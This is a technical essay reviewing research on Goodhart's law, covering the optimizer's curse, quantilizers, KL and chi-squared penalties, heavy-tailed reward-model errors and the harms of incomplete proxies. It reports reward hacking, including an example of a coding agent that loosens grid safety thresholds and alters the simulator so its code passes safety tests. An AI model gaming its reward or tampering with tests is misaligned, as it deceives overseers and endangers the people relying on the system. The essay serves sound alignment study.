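G(U) ≥ [G(P) − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). This mean equals G(P) − r·G(U), so rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

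For the 1% quantilizer, the estimate rises by 44.6 points and the penalty is 2.0 points, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 42.6. The actual gain is 44.5. For the maximiser, the estimate rises by 55 points but the penalty is 200, so the bound allows a loss of up to 145, which is the actual loss.

Weaker correlations give much weaker guarantees. The gain in proxy reward can never exceed √χ². To guarantee any improvement in true reward, the gain must be at least 44% of that maximum when r is 0.9, and 87% when r is 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where some policy improves both rewards, but the bound can't guarantee an improvement for any policy.

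They tested the idea in five settings by training policies on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. These are the median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty strength they tried (higher is better):

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
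| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every setting. In every setting except the language model, the chi-squared penalty in the table applies to how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, not just to which action it chooses in a given situation. In the insulin simulation, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the small changes accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two ways of applying the penalty are equivalent,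 and chi-squared did only slightly better than KL.

Outside a simulation, the designers would have to choose the penalty strength without seeing the true reward. The theory recommends a strength that depends on r, which is unknown unless someone can measure true reward on at least a sample of ordinary cases. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model.

### How much regret is unavoidable?

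Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do when it can only sample answers from a language model and score them with an imperfect reward model. They compare each method with a better policy S\*, which may be the ideal one. Their *coverage coefficient* C is Σ S\*(x)²/D(x), which equals 1 + χ² as defined above. (Their definition of chi-squared divergence has an extra factor of ½.) C is large when S\* often gives answers that the language model rarely gives.

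Let ε now stand for the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the model's ordinary answers. Whatever the method, there are problems where its regret is at least

¼ · √C · ε

If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 10,000, this is a quarter of the scale. We therefore can't estimate the regret from the training error without also knowing the coverage.

For best-of-n with a large enough sample, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret with two terms. The first is proportional to C/n, apart from a logarithm, and covers the risk that the sample contains no good answer. The second is proportional to √n · ε and covers the risk that the winner has an inflated score. As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises, as in the example of the million plans. At the best n, the regret grows in proportion to ε^(2/3) rather than ε. Ignoring other factors, an error of 0.001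 leads to a regret of about 0.01, ten times what the best methods achieve. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where no choice of n does better, so the weakness is in best-of-n and not in the proof. Best-of-n nearly matches the best methods if the better policy never favours any answer by more than a moderate factor.

Their alternative also draws a sample of answers, but it rejects any that score below a threshold and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. This approximates the policy that maximises expected score minus a chi-squared penalty, and its regret is at most a constant times √C · ε. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the sample grows, because the strength of the penalty doesn't depend on the number of answers.

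They tested both methods on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n with 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while their method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and their method 12.4%. The quality of the reward model affected accuracy much more than the selection method did. The answers are either right or wrong, and for such tasks the theory predicts that best-of-n will do nearly as well as possible.

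Adding random noise to each score before picking the highest can also limit optimisation. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) do this in *Privacy Without Regret* to protect the privacy of the people whose ratings trained the reward model. With enough samples, the noise has the same effect as a KL penalty, and at the right strength the regret is at most 3√C · ε. Their proof assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which rules out a case like the single bad plan. Huang and colleagues note that without such an assumption, there may be no strength at which a KL penalty reaches the best possible guarantee.

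### What the limits cost

All these methods keep the agent's choices close to the base distribution, but the best plans may be far from it. A 1% quantilizer selects a plan at most 100 times as often as the base distribution produces it. If only one in a billion of the plans that people would propose cures a disease, the quantilizer finds a cure at most once in ten million attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation restricts an agent's planning everywhere and significantly reduces its performance, and that the gain in safety is unlikely to justify the loss.

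The amount of utility lost depends on how rare the good plans are. In the example, the quantilizer loses less than half a point because thousands of plans are almost as good as the best one. In the insulin simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, training with the chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%.

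The protection also weakens if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. If a plan consists of three decisions and the agent uses q = 0.01 for each, it can make the whole plan up to 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, which is enough to select the bad plan with certainty. Quantilizing the whole plan at once avoids this, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

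That distribution must also have few intolerable plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But if one plan in 10,000 is a disaster and the disasters all have high estimates, a 1% quantilizer picks a disaster 1% of the time. If one plan in 100 is a disaster, every plan it picks may be a disaster. *Embedded Agency* also discusses where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but it may be mediocre, and then a quantilizer that stays close to it will get results that are close to mediocre.

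An alternative is to correct the proxy's errors on the behaviour that optimisation produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy, collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and adjust the proxy mainly where it scored the worse behaviour too high. They then retrain the policy and repeat the process. This resembles sending the surveyor to whichever flat has the highest estimate. On the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, the method did better than the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues and produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. It still matched or beat the other methods when the reference policy was random.

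The comparisons in these experiments came from a simulation based on the true reward, with random mistakes added. If human judges consistently preferred the worse behaviour, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method would build that preference into the repaired proxy.

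## How does choosing the highest estimate enlarge the error?

Choosing the highest estimate inflates even ordinary errors that favour no option in particular, not just extreme ones like one bad plan among a million. Suppose three flats are equally good, and a buyer's estimate of each is *unbiased*, meaning right on average. Her errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If she picks a flat before making any estimates, she gets what she expects on average. If she picks the flat with the highest estimate, she gets an average of 0.85 less than she expects, because the flat she overrates most tends to get the highest estimate. With ten flats, the average shortfall is 1.54.

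Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave the effect its name. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) shows that the gap can never favour the buyer on average. Again, *a* is the option with the highest true utility and *b* the option with the highest estimate:

P(b) − U(b) ≥ P(b) − U(a) ≥ P(a) − U(a)

The first inequality holds because *a* is truly at least as good as *b*, and the second because *b* has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error on one fixed option, and that error averages zero. So the overestimate of the chosen option averages zero or more.

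The gap is largest when the options are equally good. If the true values of three flats are one standard deviation of the error apart, the gap falls to 0.54, and if they are two apart, it falls to 0.21. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these cases, but Smith and Winkler corrected them in 2007 after a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation. The gap is also smaller when the options share errors. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to overrate or underrate each of two equally good flats by a fixed amount. If her errors are independent, she overrates the flat she chooses 75% of the time. If she always misjudges both in the same direction, she overrates it 50% of the time, and her average disappointment is zero.

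### The normal case

Now suppose the options differ in true utility, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is independent of true utility and has the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 1,000 estimates averages about 4.6.

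To find what that option is really worth, we need the average true utility of options with an estimate of p:

E[U | P = p] = p · σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_e²)

Here σ_U and σ_e are the standard deviations of true utility and error. The fraction is ½, so the winner's true utility is about 2.3. If σ_e is 0.5, the highest estimate is about 3.6, the fraction is 0.8, and the winner's true utility is about 2.9.

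The buyer's disappointment is larger than her regret. With the larger error, she expects 4.6 on average but gets 2.3, a shortfall of 2.3. The truly best of 1,000 options is worth 3.2 on average, so she loses only 0.9 by choosing as she did. Andrew Gelman makes this distinction in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), where he says that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best choice. The inflated estimate does harm when she also uses it to decide whether to move at all. If moving house is as bad for her as losing 3 points, she moves because she expects 4.6, and ends up worse off than if she had stayed.

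### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior, which is what one would believe about the option before estimating it. With normal distributions, this pulls the estimate towards the value of the average option by the fraction above. An estimate of 4.6 becomes 2.3, and the buyer is no longer disappointed on average.

The correction can also change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose flats in the buyer's price range have true values averaging 60, with a standard deviation of 10. She estimates the value of one flat, which she has seen only in photographs, at 85, with an error standard deviation of 20. She estimates another, which a friend has visited, at 75, with an error standard deviation of 5. The correction keeps a fifth of the first estimate's excess over the average and four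 fifths of the second's, giving 65 and 72, so she should take the flat her friend visited. Without the correction, a buyer who searches for a long time tends to choose one of the options she knows least about.

To apply this correction, she has to know the average and spread of true utility and the reliability of each estimate. She can't get all of this from her estimates. A variance of 2 among 1,000 estimates could come from equal parts utility and error, or almost entirely from error. If she believes the error's standard deviation is 0.5 when it is really 1, she corrects 4.6 to 3.7, which is still 1.4 too high.

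Ben-Haim asks where the required probability distributions would come from. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* makes a stronger objection, that a search over a very wide space will find whatever flaws the prior or the assumed reliabilities contain. However, Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a correction of this type reduced bias more than existing methods, in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. This is good evidence for routine business decisions, but Arbital's objection concerns searches wide enough to reach cases that nobody had in mind when choosing the prior.

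### Why the tail matters more than the variance

In the normal case, the option with the highest estimate is worse than its estimate but still good, and a wider search finds better options. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Compare the normal error with a heavy-tailed one that has the same mean and variance, a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The normal error exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws, and the heavy-tailed one about once in 4,800. With true utility normal as before, an option with a given estimate is worth on average:

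| Estimate | True utility, normal error | True utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At an estimate of 2, the heavy-tailed estimates are slightly more trustworthy than the others, so a check on ordinary options would give little warning. But when the estimates are heavy-tailed, an estimate of 10 suggests a lower true utility than an estimate of 2 does.

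An estimate of 10 can come, for example, from a true utility of 5 plus an error of 5, or from an average option, whose true utility is 0, plus an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely as the all-error case. With the heavy-tailed errors, the all-error case is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split.

### What happens as selection gets stronger

The general results use a simple model of optimisation that keeps only options whose proxy value is at least t and then raises t. An option with true utility u passes if its error e is at least t − u. If error and utility are independent, selection therefore keeps a fraction Pr(e ≥ t − u) of the options at each level u. The result depends on how much this fraction increases with u.

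With normal errors, an extra point of utility multiplies an option's chance of passing the threshold t by a factor that grows without limit as t rises. Among the options that pass, better ones therefore eventually outnumber those at any fixed level of utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average true utility of the options that pass then rises without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound and that Pr(e > t + 1)/Pr(e > t) goes to zero as t rises, where e is the error.

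With exponentially distributed errors, an extra point of true utility gives an option the same advantage at every threshold, so raising the threshold eventually stops improving the true utility of the selected options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out the case where true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the mean error is 0.1, the average utility of the selected options levels off at about 0.90.

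With heavy-tailed errors, the advantage typically disappears. An error is almost as likely to exceed 1,001 as to exceed 1,000, so bad options become almost as likely as good ones to get very high estimates. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true utility then returns to its value before any selection. Their proof requires a slightly stronger condition on the error than a heavy tail. It also requires true utility to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, because otherwise excellent options could account for many of the highest scores. The proof divides the possible values of u into four ranges. In the range around zero, selection barely changes the distribution, and in the other three the selected options are too rare to affect the average.

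This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart, though the name overstates the harm. On average, the chosen option is neither better nor worse than one picked without optimisation.

If true utility has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy works extremely well. For power laws, whose tails shrink like a power of x, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between proxy and utility among the top options then goes to 1. This supports Kwa's earlier reply to Wentworth that an unlimited error does little harm if extreme utility is sufficiently more common than extreme error.

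When the error has a power-law tail and utility is bounded, the correlation between estimated and true utility among the top options can turn negative before it fades to zero. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold for the top group. When a power-law error exceeds a given amount, it typically does so by a margin proportional to that amount, so among the options that pass, the worse ones tend to have higher estimates.

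El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from these cases that, as a rough guide, selecting less than the top 14% by a proxy may be counterproductive even when the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with true utility. The figure depends heavily on the distributions. In one of their examples, where utility also follows a power law, the harm begins only when selecting around the top one in four million.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the outcomes as the threshold rises:

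| Case | Average true utility of the selected options | Correlation between proxy and utility among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum | Goes to zero |
| Weak | Stays below a level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Goes to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

In the 2025 paper's terms, independent normal errors are benign and a return to the starting average is weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so the same example can be strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

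### Why a KL penalty does not repair a heavy tail

A KL penalty is meant to keep a language model close to the original model, where the proxy is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If the original model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any mean proxy score, however high, with a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction moves a little probability to options with very high scores. In the heavy-tailed example above, suppose a policy makes 1% of its choices among options that score more than 1,000. These options score 1,500 on average, so the mean score rises by 15, and the KL divergence is 0.17. If the policy instead makes 0.01% of its choices among options that score more than 100,000, the mean score still rises by 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0026.

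The divergence shrinks because it is roughly the probability moved times the logarithm of how many times more often the policy makes those choices. Raising the threshold a hundredfold divides the probability by 100, while the logarithm grows only from about 18 to 27. With a light tail, the divergence doesn't shrink this way, because high scores become rare so fast that the logarithm keeps up with the threshold.

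True utility cannot keep rising with the score. If true utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy can raise its average by at most 0.58 at a KL divergence of 0.17, and by at most 0.07 at 0.0026. The largest possible gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does. The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, rises from about 470,000 for the first policy to 47 million for the second, so a chi-squared penalty would strongly discourage both.

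The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, in which case true utility could also rise. They are more worried about trainers who hold the divergence fixed. Once the mean score is large, a policy can raise it further at the same divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and its other answers worse.

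Capping the reward prevents the problem, because a bounded proxy has no heavy tail. But a cap can introduce another error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both exceed the cap.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power-law tail from the largest values. If there is such a tail, the estimate should stabilize.

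Pythia's scores on random strings looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, since nobody trains a language model that starts from random strings.

Random samples include few texts from the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and a mean score only about 0.02 higher. Under heavy tails, by contrast, the theorem allows large gains in score with a small KL divergence.

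These results are reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small models. The search covered very little of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings, and it measured the proxy scores rather than their errors. A light-tailed score suggests that the errors are light-tailed but does not prove it, because a heavy-tailed utility and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out.

The results don't explain why earlier experiments found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true performance. This should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

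### Is the error independent of true utility?

Critics of the model call its assumption of independence implausible, the same objection raised against Kwa's reply. An expert judge may assess ordinary proposals well and still fail completely on one designed to manipulate them. The example of the flats involves a milder form of this problem. A seller with damp walls has more reason to pay for flattering photographs than a seller with dry ones, so the worst flats get the largest overestimates.

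Majka and El-Mhamdi replace independence with two specific kinds of dependence. In the first, utility and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the average true utility of options with a proxy value above m grows like

m · (σ_U² + c) / (σ_U² + σ_e² + 2c)

They prove that the outcome is still benign if utility has a larger variance than the error. A negative covariance can even help. If utility has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is −0.5, the fraction is 1, so the highest-rated option is on average worth its estimate.

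The condition on the variances matters because without it the fraction can be negative. If the error's standard deviation is 2 and its correlation with utility is −0.75, the fraction is −¼, so an estimate of 8 indicates a true utility of −2, even though both distributions are normal. If the amount by which photographs flatter the flats varies more than the flats' quality, and the worst flats have the most flattering photographs, the buyer ends up with a worse flat the harder she searches.

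In the second case, true utility is never below 0 and averages 1, the error has a power-law tail, and worse outcomes tend to have larger errors. Among options whose error is more than ten times its minimum, average utility is 0.01 with one tail and 0.001 with a lighter one. As the proxy rises, utility goes to zero, its minimum, which is the strong case. It falls faster with the lighter tail because of how the example ties the error to utility. Dependence between error and utility can therefore reverse the usual lesson about tails, but the example doesn't establish how often this happens.

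El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has zero mean and the same small variance at every level of utility, but a slightly heavier tail where utility is lower. As the threshold rises, options with the heaviest-tailed errors make up more and more of those that pass, and the average true utility of those options falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance at every level of utility would not reveal the problem.

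Making an estimate more accurate can make the outcome worse. Kwa and colleagues consider normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent of utility, the true utility of the chosen option rises without limit as selection gets stronger. But if the estimates become exact for every option with a true utility above 1 or below −1, only the mediocre options in between can be overestimated, and they come to fill the top of the ranking. True utility then levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the best of the mediocre options.) The unlimited rise under independent errors therefore depends partly on good options being overestimated as often as mediocre ones.

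El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose user's tastes drift towards whatever they have recently seen, and the designers' test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true performance. But the algorithm with the highest test score gets 61,099 on the test and has a true performance of 986, while the best available algorithm has a true performance of 56,539. Although El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer the simulation as an illustration and not as evidence about deployed systems, the wrong assumption about drift is enough to produce the failure on its own.

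### Does an agent have to search for its own mistakes?

All these results assume that something selects options for a high proxy value. Alex Turner objects that a capable agent need not work this way. He distinguishes an agent that wants its plans to receive high evaluations from one that uses evaluations to get something else. The flat buyer, for example, wants a dry flat. So if she knows that wide-angle photographs fool her, she avoids the estate agency that uses them, whereas an agent that wanted only high ratings from her would go to that agency first.

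Turner argues that an agent's values also guide which plans it considers. An agent that wants to make diamonds can predict that searching for plans that trick it into expecting diamonds won't produce diamonds, so it has no reason to search for such plans. He concedes that no agent escapes the optimizer's curse entirely. But an agent that compares a few sensible plans makes occasional, modest mistakes, while one that searches every possible plan for the highest rating will find the worst flaws in its evaluator. With the normal errors above, the disappointment is 0.85 for three equally good plans and 3.24 for a thousand, and a search that targets the evaluator's flaws can produce a far larger disappointment than either.

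I don't think this refutes the theorems, which describe what selection does wherever it happens. An agent can avoid only the mistakes it can foresee. The buyer who has never noticed what a wide-angle lens does has no reason to avoid that agency. If training selected the process that generates the agent's few plans for high human ratings, selection has already taken place. The trainers also have to give the agent the right values. If they mistook pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and rewarded the agent for them, it may avoid fooling itself and still fill the world with pictures.

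## What happens when the estimate leaves out something that matters?

Suppose the buyer now pays for a renovation on a fixed budget and tells the builder to get the highest score he can from her program, which rates daylight and layout from photographs. Dry walls don't raise the score, so a builder who cares only about the score spends nothing on damp-proofing and puts the money into larger windows. The program's error about damp is no longer random, because the builder causes it by moving money away from whatever the program doesn't measure.

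*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value. True utility and cost both rise with every feature, and a state is attainable only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy rises with each feature it includes but leaves out at least one.

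In any attainable state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a state maximises the proxy although an omitted feature, such as dryness, is above its minimum.
2. Reduce dryness slightly. The proxy stays the same and the cost falls, which frees some of the budget.
3. Spend what this frees on an included feature, such as daylight. The new state is attainable and has a higher proxy value, so the original state did not maximise the proxy.

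The proof requires that every feature take some resources and that the agent be able to reduce dryness without also reducing daylight. It does not depend on how much people care about dryness. The result describes the end point of optimisation but not how quickly the agent reaches it.

### A worked example

Neth illustrates the model with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. In the best attainable state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. If people can measure only happiness and use x as the proxy, the agent ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, for a true utility of 4.25.

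Whether anyone is worse off than before depends on the starting point. In this table, the agent leaves beauty alone until it has used up the budget:

| Start (x, y) | True utility at the start | Highest on the way | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), the agent can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty. After that, raising happiness by another quarter point reduces beauty by two points.

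Neth defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the regret from maximising the proxy, 2.40 here for either starting state. It is the most utility that people should give up to find out their true utility and optimise that instead. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final one. People would do better to leave the agent switched off when this loss is positive, and here it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

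### When optimisation leaves people worse off

In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm if and only if a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness requires that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of utility. Unlimited harm means that true utility ends up below any chosen level if the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −100, happiness would end at 4.32 and true utility at about −95.7.

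Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in his example, yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) leaves people slightly better off, since beauty cannot fall below 0. It is too strong because it rules out any true utility function with a floor. For example, if an S-shaped curve compresses x + y into the range from 0 to 1, the states keep the same order and the agent does the same damage, but compactness fails.

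He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every attainable state that maximises true utility. A state that maximises the proxy then cannot maximise true utility, so the ideal loss is positive. Actual Balance, the condition about the worst possible damp, instead compares the outcome with today and makes the actual loss positive. In the example, both starts satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

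Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If every attainable world without beauty is worse than today's, and optimisation removes all the beauty, it follows almost immediately that optimisation makes the world worse than it is today. But the condition shows what someone who trusts the proxy has to deny.

The outcome also depends on how much the agent can achieve. If a more capable agent raises the limit from 20 to 1,000, maximising x gives a true utility of 9.96, which is better than today's 6 at (3, 3), so Actual Balance no longer holds. However, the ideal loss grows from 2.4 to 8.0, so people are better off than today but fall further short of what they could have had. This improvement on today requires that happiness can make up for any lack of beauty. If the omitted feature were breathable air, no amount of the other features would compensate, and a more capable agent would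 still leave people worse off.

### Including every feature is not enough

A proxy can also include every feature but weight some wrongly. In the example, maximising x + y/4 leads to (4, 2), with a true utility of 6, and maximising x + y/10 leads to a true utility of 5.05. Even a weight that is far too low preserves much of the value here, because each extra point of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before. If resource use rose linearly, an agent maximising either proxy would still reduce beauty to its minimum.

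Rare errors can do more damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. One setting makes two trains crash, and people value it at 0. They value the other three at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A proxy that depends on both switches can agree with people on those three settings and still give the crash a value of 1.

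If people consider no state perfect, there is provably a proxy that differs from their values in only one state but leads to the worst possible outcome under strong optimisation. A test that limits the share of states with a wrong value can therefore exclude such proxies only if it allows no errors. If each state is a setting of 20 on/off switches, for example, one wrong state is about one in a million. The theorem establishes that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

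### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about true utility to make it safe. They assume the agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests.

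They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- *Contemporary value* is the best expected true utility of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- *Primordial value* is the best expected true utility that a highly capable agent achieves by maximising a goal that contains no information about what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary goal.

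They assume that the primordial value is much lower than the contemporary value, and they call a result catastrophic if its expected true utility is below a threshold between the two. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a catastrophe in this sense can be quite mild.

Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about true utility. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One comes up heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the primordial result. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least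 2.3 billion bits. A person who compares two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

A simplified case shows why the requirement is so large. Suppose all outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so in a typical group, the outcome with the highest proxy value has to be better than one picked at random. If nothing learned about one group applies to another, the designer has to supply information about each group separately.

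The conclusion depends on these assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes are attainable.
- Which outcomes are attainable says nothing about which ones are good.
- The true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

The last assumption rules out generalisation. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about a blackout the next day. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same true utility. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They expect this to help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

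This seems too pessimistic. If "the grid runs much as it does today" is one group, a capable agent can almost always reach it. Then p is close to 1, and the minimum falls from billions of bits to about two. The larger figure therefore comes from assuming independence and ignorance, not only from the complexity of human values. A safe objective may still be hard to write, since the theorem gives only a lower limit.

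Marklund and colleagues also suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes of data, and that a designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. However, D relates to the information needed to find some safe outcome. If most details of an outcome don't affect its safety, finding a safe one takes far less information than describing it in full.

### Enough capability, but not too much

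Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they really turn out. The theorem gives no method for finding the right pressure, and the improvement could be tiny.

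Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the practical question of how far to go. In a similar model with independent, normally distributed true utilities, the gain over the base policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true utility, and p is now the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

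Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward and training smaller reward models on its preferences. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, even though it assumes that answers to a question are independent and real answers resemble one another.

### Must a proxy eventually do harm?

Stuart Armstrong separates two claims in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. The first is that maximising a proxy almost always achieves less true utility than maximising true utility itself, which is close to a tautology. The second is that true utility eventually falls as the proxy is maximised, which is not true of proxies in general.

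For any true utility U that eventually falls when an agent maximises a proxy P, Armstrong constructs another utility, U′ = 2P − U, that rises by more than P does. In Neth's example, U is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. We can use x + 3 as the proxy, so that it equals U at the starting point (3, 3). Then U′ is x − y + 6, which suits somebody who likes happiness and dislikes beauty. When the agent maximises x, the proxy rises by 1.25 and U falls by 1.75, but U′ rises by 4.25. The proxy is equally far from U and U′ in every state, so we cannot tell from the size of its error which of the two is the true utility.

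This symmetry also matters to an agent that doesn't know true utility. Suppose it knows the proxy's value for every policy and considers any pattern of errors as likely as the same pattern with the signs reversed. The errors then average zero for each policy, so the policy's expected true utility equals its proxy value. The agent should therefore maximise the proxy, even though it knows the proxy is imperfect.

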